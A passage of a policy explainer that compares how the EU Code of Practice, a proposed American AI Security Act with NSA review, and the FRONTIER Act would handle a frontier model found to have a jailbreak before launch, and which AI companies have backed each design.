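In the EU, a developer that signs the Code agrees not to release a model unless the developer itself judges the risks acceptable, and it must explain that judgement in a report to the AI Office. The AI Office is unlikely to finish its own evaluation within a week, but it could still investigate after the launch and have the Commission restrict the model. A possible fine of hundreds of millions of dollars might persuade the developer to wait.

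The American AI Security Act would be the most likely to stop the launch. The NSA would have had the model for about three weeks and might have found the jailbreak itself. It could recommend a fix and take up to 30 more days to check it, and the developer would generally have to comply. The result would be different if the jailbreak helped with fraud instead of attacks on power stations, because the review covers only certain dangers. The developer could launch on Monday if the NSA had already used its full 60 days without reaching a decision.

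### Which companies back which design

All six signatories of the White House Accord have publicly accepted outside assessment in principle, but fewer have backed a legal duty. On 15 September 2026, OpenAI said it supports parts of the FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that this was the first time the company had supported a federal requirement for third-party assessment. OpenAI would gain a single national rule in place of several state ones. It can also afford an IVO more easily than most of its rivals, though the thresholds exempt the smallest ones.

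In Europe, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole Code of Practice. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the promise to use outside evaluators. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Meta later promised in Washington to use an outside auditor, under an accord that no regulator enforces.

The NSA review proposed in Gottheimer's bill has the least visible support from industry, and MeriTalk names no company that backs the bill. The review would also be the hardest for a developer to influence. In every design that a leading developer has endorsed, developers choose their own private evaluators. They may want to avoid a strict evaluator, but they also have trade secrets to protect.
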